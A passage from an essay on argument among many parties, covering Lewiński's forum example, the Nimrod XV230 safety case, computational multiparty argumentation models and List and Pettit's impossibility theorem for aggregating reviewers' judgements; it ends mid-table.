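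The sentence makes one assertion, which all four readers may challenge. It also certifies something to the regulator and may promise something to the customer. A Hamblin-style list of commitments that recorded only the words would be accurate for the evaluator and the critic. For the regulator and the customer, it would also have to record what the company owes and to whom.

Readers can also ask the company which act it meant to perform. Wanderer's *Clarifying illocutionary force* argues that asking during an exchange has a different function from asking afterwards. The regulator can ask before it accepts the certification, while the company can still reword it. If a customer asks after something has gone wrong, the company's lawyers will probably answer.

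## Several critics, one claim: who must answer, and what silence means

The regulator, the evaluator, the customer and the critic may each object to a different part of the company's safety claim without agreeing about anything else. With a single opponent, it is clear whom the company has to answer and whose silence counts, but with four it is less clear whether the company owes each a separate defence and whether those who say nothing have accepted the claim.

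### Four critics of one forum post

Lewiński studied a group like this in *The Collective Antagonist* (2010). His example comes from PoliticalForum, an online discussion group, in the last weeks of the 2008 American presidential campaign. A plumber in Ohio had asked Barack Obama about his tax plans. Obama replied that only businesses bringing in more than $250,000 a year would pay more, and added that "when you spread the wealth around, it's good for everybody". A forum user called Mark took this as proof that Obama was a socialist. Another user, Jenius, defended the plan, and Mark answered with a short post that contained two arguments against it:

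- The plan would wreck the economy. Two thirds of those it taxed were small businesses, which would have to dismiss staff or close, and small business was the backbone of the economy.
- The plan raised everyone's taxes, because it taxed small businesses and would also repeal President Bush's tax cuts.

Four users replied, the first after two minutes and the last after nearly 34 hours.

| Critic | Objection to Mark's post | Own view of the election |
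|---|---|---|
| Gaar | Obama now says that he won't repeal the tax cuts | Seems to agree with Mark |
| Jenius | A business that earns so much should pay more, and may not be a small business | For Obama |
| Hollywood | What percentage of small businesses make a profit of $250,000? | For Obama |
| Lone Wolf | The backbone of the economy was heavy industry, which earned money from exports | Against both main candidates |

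Lewiński calls the four critics a collective antagonist, though all they have in common is their target. Small-group researchers had already described "tag-team argument", in which several people build a case together for a position they share, and Jenius and Hollywood come close to that. Gaar, though, was correcting Mark while otherwise seeming to agree with him. Lewiński reconstructs Mark's position as "one should not vote for Obama", which Lone Wolf also accepted. So probably half of Mark's critics agreed with his conclusion but attacked his reasons.

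Lewiński calls this criticism horizontal because the critics challenge different parts of one argument. Criticism is vertical when several people challenge the same part in turn, each going deeper than the last. A single opponent who kept asking "why?" could do the same, so vertical criticism is closer to what the two-party models describe.

The critics' objections overlap more than Lewiński suggests. Jenius and Hollywood both doubted that a firm earning so much was a small business, and a single definition of "small business" would have answered them both. Hollywood's question about percentages is separate and doesn't contradict Mark's figure. Small businesses could make up two thirds of those who pay the tax even if only a few in every hundred small businesses paid it, though in that case the tax would hardly ruin the economy.

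### More scrutiny, and more to answer

In such a forum, the freedom rule and the burden-of-proof rule are hard to follow together, because the more people are free to object, the more a proponent has to defend. Sally Jackson, writing in 1998 about Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, noticed that open access helps people follow the freedom rule but makes the burden-of-proof rule easy to break, because a user who meets an awkward objection can change the subject or leave. Lewiński is more concerned that even a user who stays, and is able and willing to defend a position, may not manage to answer everybody.

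Many critics test a claim better than one. Suppose a claim has a flaw and each critic, working independently, has a 20% chance of spotting it. The chance that four critics all miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 59%. Lewiński makes the same point without numbers, saying that in an open forum it matters less if no single critic is ingenious enough to find every weakness.

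When there are several critics, the extra work falls on the person who must answer them. A single critic who objects to every answer raises one objection per round. If four critics each object to every answer, the proponent faces 4 objections in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. Real threads stop long before that because people lose interest. Mark's post started four disputes, all of which ended without a conclusion when people stopped posting.

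Some objections in open forums are irrelevant, repetitive or abusive, and some misrepresent what they attack. Lewiński argues that defenders still face a problem when every objection is relevant, civil and new, because a defender has to stay consistent from one reply to the next and a group of critics does not. For example, one critic, Jenius, told Mark to read Obama's plan. Another, Lone Wolf, said Obama was making it up as he went along and asked why anyone listened to him. Mark couldn't take both pieces of advice, but neither critic has to answer for the other. If he accused them jointly of contradicting themselves, he would be committing the collateral straw man.

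Lewiński also concludes that a reply written for several critics at once may look sloppy as an answer to one of them and still be the best move available against all of them together. That seems right as a judgement of the arguer, who has limited time, but it doesn't make the claim any better supported, because part of that critic's objection remains unanswered.

### What a proponent owes to several critics

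In pragma-dialectics, a successful defence counts only against the same opponent. Taken literally, this rule would let every newcomer to a forum demand the whole defence again. A more workable rule would require the proponent to answer each distinct objection once, in public, whoever raises it. The proponent could then refer anyone who repeated the objection to that answer.

Some objections also matter more than others, depending on the structure of the argument. Mark's two arguments are independent, so he could grant Gaar's point about the Bush tax cuts, drop the claim about everyone's taxes and keep his argument about the economy. Lone Wolf's objection threatens only the argument about the economy. But both arguments depend on the claim that the tax falls on small businesses, which Jenius and Hollywood dispute. If Mark had time for one reply, he should have written it to them. Every link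 in his argument about the economy has to hold, so he cannot win it by answering most of the objections and ignoring one.

#### Repeated objections and shared ground

Two people who raise the same objection may need different answers because they accept different premises. Ann wants the software company to release its flaw-finding model to everyone. Ben objects that criminals would exploit the flaws before anyone could fix them. Ann replies that software owners can install a fix within a day, and Ben, who believes that too, is satisfied. Then Carla makes the same objection. Ann can refer her to the answer she gave Ben, but that answer fails if Carla doesn't believe owners can act so quickly. Ann would then have to defend that premise, but she wouldn't have to start the whole argument again.

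The distinction between ground shared by all parties and ground shared by some is useful here. The two-party models treat common ground as a single stock of premises, and assume the parties either have enough of it to argue or don't. Lewiński reports that Sylvan thought a polylogue needs only "common ground for each pair of parties" who manage to communicate. Sylvan was writing about logics, but speakers of different languages can also take part in one polylogue if others translate for them.

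Parties can pass on premises in the same way. If Ann can't persuade Carla that owners install fixes quickly, Ben may be able to, by arguing from a premise he and Carla both accept. Ann may also defend the same release plan to Ben on one ground and to Dev on another, even if no single argument would convince both. But she has to be able to hold all her premises at once, or she will have the same problem as a government that gave both replies in the budget debate.

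A proponent needs some protection against critics who reopen settled points just by doubting them. In a critical discussion, an opponent may ask the proponent to defend any premise they have not both accepted, without giving a reason. If hundreds of critics can do this, the proponent may never finish. One solution is to let the first critic ask without giving a reason, but require later critics to say what is wrong with the existing answer. This is a small burden, since later critics can read the earlier exchange.

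But the first critic may have been easy to satisfy. Gaar, for example, seems to have been on Mark's side. A proponent could arrange for a friend to raise a serious objection and accept a weak answer, and then tell everyone else that the matter was closed. So the later critic should only have to point out a gap in the answer, not prove that the claim is false.

#### Critics who have a rival position

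As in any mixed dispute, Carla must defend her own plan, release to vetted teams only, when someone asks her to. That duty is separate from her objection to Ann's plan, since Carla may be right about criminals even if her own vetting scheme is hopeless. If her objection also applies to her own plan, Ann can point that out. This would show that the objection is no reason to prefer Carla's plan, but it would not answer the objection.

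Lewiński suggests joining the two burdens as one possible remedy for overloaded defenders. Under a requirement of "constructive criticism", people could attack a position only if they could present and defend a stronger one. This would reduce the number of objections, but it would also silence useful critics. Gaar, who only wanted to correct a fact, would first have needed a better tax argument. The requirement also conflicts with the freedom rule. A milder version would require critics to say whether they have a rival position and to defend it on request. The audience would then know what each critic wants, and no one would be excluded.

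Lewiński also suggests that further criticism should wait until the proponent has had a proper chance to answer earlier objections. This helps with the number of objections. However, the earliest critics would then decide what the argument is about, and a grave objection might wait behind ten trivial ones. Someone would also have to run the queue, and the forums he studied had no moderator.

#### Concessions

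If each party has a single public list of commitments, anyone who concedes a point to one party has conceded it to all of them. Once Mark admits to Gaar that Obama will not repeal the tax cuts, Hollywood can use the admission too. But if a speaker makes clear that they are granting a premise only for the sake of argument, it holds only within that exchange.

A concession binds only the person who makes it. If Ben concedes to Ann that owners install fixes quickly, she can hold Ben to that, but she can't hold Carla to it. Lewiński observes that arguers may pursue a point in one part of a polylogue mainly to use it in another, with different people. Ann may tell Carla that Ben agrees about the fixes, and Carla may find that worth knowing, but Carla still hasn't conceded the point herself.

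The same holds when critics accept an answer. A tag team with one position has one list of commitments, so when one member gives up an objection, the proponent can hold the others to that. The members of a collective antagonist share no such list, so Mark could satisfy Gaar completely and still have to answer Hollywood. No single opponent could end the argument by changing their mind.

### When silence concedes

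The rule that an unanswered claim counts as conceded makes some sense when two people take turns, because only one person can answer and both know it is that person's turn. Even then, the rule can be unfair.

Treating silence as concession gives absurd results in the forum thread. On Lewiński's count, four critics each attacked a different part of Mark's post. That makes sixteen combinations of critic and part, with an objection in four and silence in the other twelve. By this rule, the critics made twelve concessions, and three of them accepted each part of the post. Yet Hollywood, who supported Obama, would hardly have agreed that Obama was going to ruin the economy by raising taxes on its "backbone". Hollywood said nothing about the backbone because the question about percentages seemed more useful, or because nobody had time to attack everything.

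The silence of someone defending a claim is just as hard to interpret. A person who answers eight out of ten objections may have no reply to the other two, but they may also have missed them, answered them elsewhere or run out of time. According to the linguist Susan Herring, whom Lewiński quotes, many opening messages in online discussions get no response.

Silence means more when the silent person knew about the claim, had a fair chance to reply and was responsible for replying. An engineer whose job is to approve a design, and who reads it and says nothing, can't easily complain afterwards that nobody asked. The engineer then shares responsibility for the design, even if nobody has tested it. But the silence is evidence that the design is good only if the engineer checked it.

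A record of an argument among many parties needs at least three options for each critic's position on each part of a claim: accepted, disputed and not examined. If silence counted as agreement, the parts a critic had not examined would be recorded as accepted. Some reviewers of AI developers' risk reports comment on only one chapter of a long document, and they face the same choice about whether to mark the other chapters as accepted or not examined.

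### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had ignited on a duct carrying very hot air, and that it had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. Several years before the fire, three organisations had drawn up or checked a safety case meant to identify such hazards in the aircraft.

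His executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, sets out who did what between 2001 and 2005.

| Organisation | Its role | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Drew up the first two phases of the safety case | Assess the hazards properly, or tell its customer how many it had left unfinished |
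| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed the work as the customer, and carried out the third phase | Read the manufacturer's reports carefully, or check the work in any other way |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Read any of the reports before signing off the work |

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct. So between 40% and 70% of the hazards still needed work. For many of them, the reports contained only a vague recommendation that somebody should do more.

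At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. Neither QinetiQ nor the project team asked the questions that would have revealed the unfinished work, and both approved it. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.

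Each organisation could suppose that another had done or would do the checking. BAE Systems left "further work" for somebody else. The project team accepted the manufacturer's assurance and, in Haddon-Cave's phrase, "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ was meant to advise the team independently but accepted the same assurance, so the Ministry had two signatures but no independent check. Each signature probably made the other more reassuring, though the summary attributes the false sense of security to the misleading handover. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

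BAE Systems at first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, a page of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Responding later to the report, BAE accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures. This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's charge that the company deliberately withheld information from its customer.

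#### Three organisations and no critic

If the safety case was one half of a two-party exchange, BAE Systems was the proponent and the project team was the opponent. But in the third phase the project team became a proponent, because it finished the case itself and ruled on hazards it should have been questioning BAE Systems about. The only remaining critic was QinetiQ, which hadn't read the reports.

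The Nimrod safety case had two organisations with a duty to question it, and neither did so effectively. Mark's four critics had no duty to examine his post, yet they found several weaknesses in a day and a half. The earlier calculation, in which four critics catch a flaw 59% of the time, assumes that each looks for it independently. If each relies on another to look, adding critics doesn't help, and it may do harm, because a reader who sees several signatures will assume that several people checked.

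The project team and QinetiQ signed off the work rather than staying silent, so on paper the safety case passed even the pragma-dialectical test of express acceptance. Haddon-Cave held them answerable for it, but their sign-off did not make the aircraft safer. Express acceptance by someone who has not read the argument is no better evidence than silence.

The critics also needed no special ingenuity, because the manufacturer's own reports recorded H73 as open and unclassified. An engineer who read that far could have asked why, without proposing a different safety case or a better design for the duct. A rule that criticism must be constructive might have excluded that question.

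The existing two-party rules for proponents and opponents are enough to find fault with each organisation. BAE Systems misled its customer, the customer didn't ask for a proper defence, and the adviser didn't advise. But those rules don't cover how the failures reinforced one another. Haddon-Cave recommended changes to both the "bilateral and triangular relationships" between the Ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, so he thought the arrangement among the three needed attention as well as each pair.

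Haddon-Cave also describes a "general malaise", a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that might have approved a poor safety case even if one organisation had done all the checking. According to Human Factors 101, he called the work an "archaeological" exercise, in which people looked for old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. The Nimrod example is evidence that several reviewers can all fail to review, but because they all assumed the aircraft was safe, it can't show how much their reliance on each other was to blame.

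#### Other causes of the loss

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss of XV230. But he traced the physical cause of the fire to design flaws from three periods: the original hot-air duct in about 1969, an addition to the duct system in about 1979, and the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

A duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, the same year as the handover meetings, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In *Piper 25*, a later speech published on the Judiciary UK site, he said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. He also mentioned the difficulty of maintaining an ageing aircraft and the heavy use of Nimrods over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

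He also gave organisational causes a major part. *The Nimrod Review* describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation, after a defence review in 1998, concentrated on reorganising itself and on cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod warned of low manning, declining experience and "perceived overstretch generally". These pressures affected the project team while it was supposed to be checking the safety case, so they may also help explain why nobody read it properly. If the Ministry's replacement aircraft had not been late, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

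The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry's equipment organisation, DE&S, describes as an independent regulator for defence aviation. The authority has a duty to question the safety of military aircraft and does not need a project team to hire it.

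## Computer models of many-party argument, and the problem of combining verdicts

A record of who accepts and who disputes each part of a claim gives a verdict on the claim only once the separate judgements are combined. Human committees often leave the method of combining them vague. Programmers who want software agents to argue with one another have to specify it, because a program needs rules for who may speak, when the argument stops and what the result is.

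### Arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows

Many of these programs use abstract argumentation, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and represented only which ones attack which, using a graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. A semantics is a rule that determines which arguments in any such graph are accepted.

Take three arguments about an AI model:

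- a: The company has retrained the model since March.
- b: The model failed a safety test in March.
- c: The model is safe to release.

Suppose that argument a attacks argument b, and b attacks argument c. Nothing attacks a, so it stands. It defeats b, which is the only argument against c, so c stands too.

This is how "grounded" semantics works. *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion* (Bonzon and Maudet, 2011) defines it with a function F. For any set of arguments S, F(S) contains every argument that S defends by attacking all of that argument's attackers, along with any argument that has no attackers. Starting from the empty set gives F(∅) = {a}, then F({a}) = {a, c}, and then F({a, c}) = {a, c} again, so the calculation stops. Every graph has exactly one such result. If a graph contains only two arguments and they attack each other, F(∅) is empty and grounded semantics accepts neither.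 Some other semantics would allow a reasoner to accept either one and reject the other.

### Why most protocols have two sides

Dung's graph has no parties. The protocol, which is the set of rules for who may make which move and when, introduces them. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, reviews protocols that descend from Hamblin's and gives a general definition in which, for each topic, the proponents are the participants with a positive view of it and the opponents are those who doubt it. Prakken assumes that anyone else is neutral. Lewiński objects that this keeps the dialogue two-party "by a theoretical fiat".

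Prakken's definition is more flexible than that objection suggests. Each side can have any number of members, and a dialogue can have several topics, with different people on each side of each one. The prize committee would fit, with one topic for each candidate. But Prakken defines the winners separately for each topic, and his general definition does not require that exactly one candidate win. Splitting the committee's question into yes-or-no questions left out the same requirement.

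Dignum and Vreeswijk, in *Towards a Test Bed for Multi-Party Dialogues*, list the decisions that a designer faces as soon as there is a third participant:

- Can participants join late or leave early? In a two-party dialogue both have to stay.
- Who hears each message, and who speaks next?
- May one participant repeat another's argument? Two-party systems often ban repetition to prevent endless loops, but when a different person repeats an argument, it may show support.
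- Does a persuasion dialogue succeed when everyone is convinced, when most people are, or when certain designated people are?

They expect proofs about such systems to be harder than proofs about two-party systems, which are already difficult. Bonzon and Maudet mention a further obstacle, that the correct collective outcome isn't obvious.

Designers have therefore often added agents but kept two sides. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) describes software that argues on behalf of people who disagree about sharing something they own together, such as a group photo. Agents can work in teams, but there are always two teams, and a team forfeits when none of its members has anything to add. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* adds a neutral adjudicator to the two sides, as in a court.

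In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform based on Prakken's rules and used it for 192 debates on British politics among 13 people and 9 configurations of language models. They call the platform "multi-agent", but every debate has one left-leaning and one right-leaning speaker. In some configurations, several software agents work together on one speaker's reply.

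### A forum where nobody takes sides

Dignum and Vreeswijk also wrote a small program with three agents of equal standing and no proponent or opponent. The agents conduct an inquiry, in which they look for an answer together:

1. All messages go to a public forum and are open to everyone.
2. On its turn, an agent goes through its own unanswered questions. It posts any that are not yet on the forum and reads the new answers to the others.
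3. It stores every answer, even one it can't use yet, and checks whether it knows how to carry out each step. If it doesn't know how to do a step, it posts that step as a new question.
4. It then reads the other agents' questions and posts any answer that nobody has given yet.
5. After seven rounds, or 21 turns, the program stops, whether or not anyone has an answer.

In the sample run, Arie asks how to repair a flat tyre. Bill tells him to buy a new one, and Claude tells him to find the leak and seal it. Arie doesn't know how to buy a tyre or how to inspect one, so he asks about both. Claude tells him to put the tyre in a bucket and watch for bubbles. Arie can do this, and he repairs the tyre.

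Dignum and Vreeswijk report no measurements beyond this run. The program does without two opposing sides because they made its agents cooperative and honest, which removes most of the disagreement. They describe extending it to persuasion as a big step, because the agents would then have to handle inconsistent information and find counterarguments.

The fixed number of rounds also avoids the harder problem of a network of agents that may never settle on which arguments stand. Methods for working this out usually assume a fixed number of agents, a central structure, or a duty to reveal how each argument was built. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier proof that without these assumptions, when any number of agents can come and go and each acts in its own time, no algorithm can guarantee that the system will settle.

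### Many agents and one issue

In Bonzon and Maudet's model, the agents all know the same arguments and can disagree only about which arguments attack which.

1. Each agent reports whether it accepts the issue. A central authority privately assigns it to a side, PRO or CON.
2. The issue goes on a public board, and CON moves first.
3. The agents on the side whose turn it is propose moves without consulting one another. A move asserts an attack or denies one already on the board. It is allowed only if it changes the status of the issue in that side's favour.
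4. The authority plays one of the allowed moves, and the turn passes to the other side. An attack counts only while more agents have asserted it than denied it.
5. No agent may make the same move twice. The debate ends when the side whose turn it is has no allowed move.

Bonzon and Maudet judge the outcome by comparing it with a "merged" graph, which contains every attack that a majority of the agents believe in.

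Their first example uses only letters, but the arguments about the retrained model fit it:

- Agent 1 thinks that retraining cancels the March failure but also makes the company's other safety evidence out of date. So a attacks both b and c, and Agent 1 rejects c.
- Agent 2 thinks that the failure would count against release, but that retraining cancels it. So c stands.
- Agent 3 thinks that the failure counts against release and that retraining changes nothing. So Agent 3 rejects c.

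Agents 1 and 3 are therefore CON, and Agent 2 is PRO. Agent 1 first asserts that a attacks c, and Agent 2 denies it. Agent 3 then asserts that b attacks c, and Agent 2 replies that a attacks b. Agent 3 denies that. One agent now supports this attack and one opposes it, so it no longer counts. Agent 2 has no move left, so c is rejected.

In the merged graph, however, c stands. Agents 1 and 2 both believe that a attacks b, so b falls, and only Agent 1 believes that a attacks c. The debate had a different result because Agent 1 never mentioned that a attacks b, a point that would have helped the other side. Bonzon and Maudet say that no sequence of moves could have reached the merged result. Agent 1's silence about a point it accepts is another reason not to read silence as disagreement or agreement.

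The larger side doesn't always win. In another example, a single PRO agent defeats two CON agents because each CON agent believes in a different attack on the issue, just as the critics in the forum thread had different objections to the same target. The PRO agent can cancel each attack, and neither CON agent can support the other's.

Bonzon and Maudet also prove that some sequence of moves leads to the merged result if no side has enough votes both to establish and to remove the same attack. Other sequences may lead to a different result, depending on which moves the authority picks. The two also find that agents can harm their own side by adding a second vote to an attack already on the board. In a six-agent example, two agents vote for an attack that is useful to them at the time, but their side later needs to remove it and no longer has enough votes.

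These are proofs and small worked examples, with no data on how often debates go wrong. In a related study, *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates*, Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues consider agents that look for the smallest changes to the graph that would give them what they want. Bonzon and Maudet acknowledge that the division into PRO and CON depends on having one issue. If the agents cared about different issues, two groups would not be enough.

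### One advocate for each answer

Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, in *Multi-Party Argument from Experience*, do without the two groups. Their program, PISA, decides which of several categories a case belongs to. Each category has its own advocate, and a chairperson runs the discussion without supporting any of them. Wardeh, Coenen and Bench-Capon's *Multiagent Based Classification Using Argumentation From Experience* explains that two categories produce a two-party dialogue and more categories produce a multi-party one. So PISA counts parties by position, as Lewiński does.

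Each advocate has a separate database of past cases and searches it for rules, such as "applicants in good health get priority". A rule's confidence is the percentage of cases with the features named in the rule that ended up in the category it predicts. If 100 applicants in the database were in good health and 56 of them got priority, the rule has a confidence of 56%.

1. The chairperson picks an advocate, who proposes a rule for its own category. The rule's confidence must be above a set threshold, which was 50% in the experiments.
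2. In each later round, every advocate may make one move or stay silent. It can propose a better rule for its own category, or attack a rival's rule, for example by adding a feature of the case that lowers the rule's confidence.
3. The chairperson records the moves on a tree that every advocate can see. A defeated rule recovers if all the attacks on it are defeated.
4. The discussion ends after two rounds without a move, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Normally the advocate with the strongest undefeated rule wins, but ties are possible.

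Wardeh and colleagues demonstrate this with data on admission applications to nursery schools in Ljubljana, Slovenia, in the 1980s. Of the 12,960 applications, only 328 were "highly recommended". The researchers had four advocates argue about one of those 328.

The advocate for "highly recommended" opened with a rule that had 52.38% confidence. The advocates for "not recommended" and "priority" replied with rules at 55.55% and 55.72%. The advocate for "special priority" then pointed out that the family was complete, which cut the opening rule's confidence to 20%. The advocate for "highly recommended" proposed a new rule at 85.71%. The advocate for "priority" countered with one at 86.95%, but the advocate for "not recommended" pointed out that the family had no social problems, which cut that rule's confidence to 20%. A final attempt by the advocate for "priority" failed for the same reason,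 so "highly recommended" won, which was the correct answer.

The advocate for "special priority" never proposed a rule for its own category but found weaknesses in two of its rivals' rules. The advocate for "not recommended" defeated the best argument for "priority", which helped "highly recommended" win. In the three-flights example, a reason that defeated one rival also helped another.

The winning rule contained the same features that had lowered the opening rule's confidence to 20%. The confidence was 20% in one advocate's database and 85.71% in another's. Wardeh and colleagues suggest that the first advocate had seen very few "highly recommended" cases. PISA doesn't combine the two databases to check which figure is more reliable, so an advocate with an unusual database could win with a rule that would look weak in the pooled records.

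Wardeh and colleagues compared PISA with five standard classification programs, which received all the data at once. They tested PISA with four single advocates and with four groups of four, each group supporting one category. The table gives the average accuracy over ten tests.

| Program | Nursery applications | Welfare benefit claims, with 20% of the records wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, four advocates | 95.45% | 92.64% |
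| PISA, four groups of four | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Best of three programs that also use association rules | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| Decision tree that splits on the most frequent features | 100% | 93.32% |
| Decision tree that splits on the most informative features | 98.75% | 90.11% |

PISA did much better than the other programs that use the same kind of rules. Wardeh and colleagues also conclude that it handles errors in the data well, because the decision trees lost more accuracy than PISA's groups did. But the two columns come from different data sets, so the drop may be partly due to the subject matter. Single advocates did slightly worse than one of the decision trees on the faulty data. All the cases also had a recorded answer to check against, unlike a question such as who should get access to a new AI model.

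Members of a PISA group suggest moves to a leader, who chooses one. This prevents them from contradicting each other in public but also hides any disagreement about their reasons. Wardeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that PISA reaches a result by argument instead of voting. A panel of human reviewers may still disagree after everyone has spoken, and then needs a way to combine their judgements.

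### Three reviewers and two premises

Suppose that a panel will accept a company's safety claim if and only if the tests were sound and the safeguards hold. Its three reviewers reach these judgements:

| | Were the tests sound? | Do the safeguards hold? | Accept the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

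Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it as the discursive dilemma. It resembles the circle among the three prize candidates, where every separate vote is also correct but the results are inconsistent.

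The dilemma arises even though the claim has only two sides. Reviewers 2 and 3 both oppose the claim, but if an analyst merged them into one opponent, that opponent would hold both that the tests were sound and that they weren't. The company could satisfy Reviewer 2 completely by improving its safeguards, but Reviewer 3 would still object to the tests.

### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

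A different way of counting votes might seem to solve the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit proved that no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of judgements that individually consistent reviewers might hold, provided each reviewer has a view on every statement.
- Anonymity: all reviewers count equally, so swapping two of them changes nothing.
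- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the reviewers' judgements about that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group's verdicts are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them. Completeness means that for every statement in question, the group accepts either the statement or its denial.

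The theorem holds for two or more reviewers and for any set of statements that includes two independent premises, their conjunction ("both are true") and the denial of each of these three.

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Consider the statements "the tests were sound", "the safeguards hold" and "they are not both true". Exactly two of the three reviewers accept each one. Under anonymity it doesn't matter which two, and under systematicity the group must treat all three statements alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because completeness then makes it accept that the tests were unsound, that the safeguards fail, and that the tests were sound and the safeguards hold.

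The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers, n. Let (n − 1)/2 of them accept both premises, one accept only the tests, one accept only the safeguards, and the rest accept neither. Each of the three statements then has (n + 1)/2 supporters. With an even number, a tie on one premise is enough, because the premise and its denial have equal support and must get the same verdict.

The problem therefore extends beyond majority voting. Later theorems, including one by Franz Dietrich and List in 2007, replaced some of the conditions with weaker ones and showed that when the statements have enough logical connections, only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one person's judgements, satisfies the conditions.

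### Voting on a graph of arguments

The dilemma also arises when people evaluate a graph of arguments. Suppose that "The model is safe" has two attackers, "The tests were unsound" and "The safeguards fail", and that each attacker and its denial attack each other. Each reviewer marks every argument as in, out or undecided. An argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out.

Reviewers 1 and 2 mark "The tests were unsound" as out, and Reviewers 1 and 3 mark "The safeguards fail" as out, so both attackers of "The model is safe" are out by majority. But Reviewers 2 and 3 mark "The model is safe" as out, so it is also out by majority, which breaks the rule.

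Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé (2010) studied voting argument by argument and found that it can break the rules in this way. They also proved a general impossibility result and showed that restricting the judgements people may hold can avoid it. Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi (2011) proposed more cautious methods, whose result must be compatible with each person's own view. The most cautious one starts by marking an argument in or out only if everyone marks it that way, then adjusts the marks so that the whole graph is legal. The three reviewers here are not unanimous about any argument, so this method would leave the panel undecided about all of them and without a verdict, although no reviewer would have to support a verdict they reject.

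Bonzon and Maudet's agents vote instead on which arguments attack which, and their first example is also a discursive dilemma. Two of the three agents reject argument c, but c stands in the graph built from the attacks that most of them believe in. Bonzon and Maudet note that voting directly on which arguments stand would lose information about why people accept or reject them. This is a good reason to vote on attacks if the panel wants its verdict to follow from its reasons, but two of its members would then have to defend a conclusion they think is wrong.

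### What each way out costs

Any method that produces usable verdicts has to break one of List and Pettit's conditions. The table applies six methods to the three reviewers.

| Method | Result for the three reviewers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Accept the claim | Systematicity: the panel accepts a claim that two of its three members reject |
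| Vote only on the conclusion | Reject the claim | Completeness: the panel has no view on the premises, so it gives no reasons |
| Require more than a two-thirds majority for every statement | No verdict on anything | Completeness |
| Accept a premise or the claim only if every reviewer does, and otherwise accept its denial | Reject both premises and the claim | Systematicity: the panel treats a statement differently from its denial |
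| Let one specialist decide each premise | Depends on who decides what | Anonymity and systematicity |
| Use majority voting only when the reviewers' views line up | The method does not apply | Universal domain |

The two-thirds requirement prevents contradictions because a contradiction here needs three statements. If each had more than two thirds of the votes, fewer than one third of the reviewers would reject each one, so at least one reviewer would accept all three, which no consistent reviewer can do. With k premises, the majority must be greater than k/(k + 1). A safety case with nine premises would need more than 90% for each, so a panel of ten or fewer would have to be unanimous. The panel can also end up with no verdict on the claim. If three of four reviewers accept each of two premises but only two accept both, the panel accepts both premises but splits evenly on the claim.

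Letting a specialist decide each premise is attractive when reviewers have different expertise. It also suits reviewers who have examined only one part of a claim, whom the theorem would not cover because they have no view on the rest. But if Reviewer 2 decides about the tests and Reviewer 3 about the safeguards, the panel accepts the claim, although both of them reject it. If they swap subjects, the panel rejects both premises.

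Reviewers' views line up if the reviewers can stand in a row so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion might bring a panel closer to this arrangement, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

The choice among these methods also affects how often a panel makes mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority is then right about a given premise 78.4% of the time. The table compares three methods in two cases, one where the claim is true and one where the tests were sound but the safeguards fail.

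| Method | Chance of accepting a true claim | Chance of accepting the claim when the safeguards fail |
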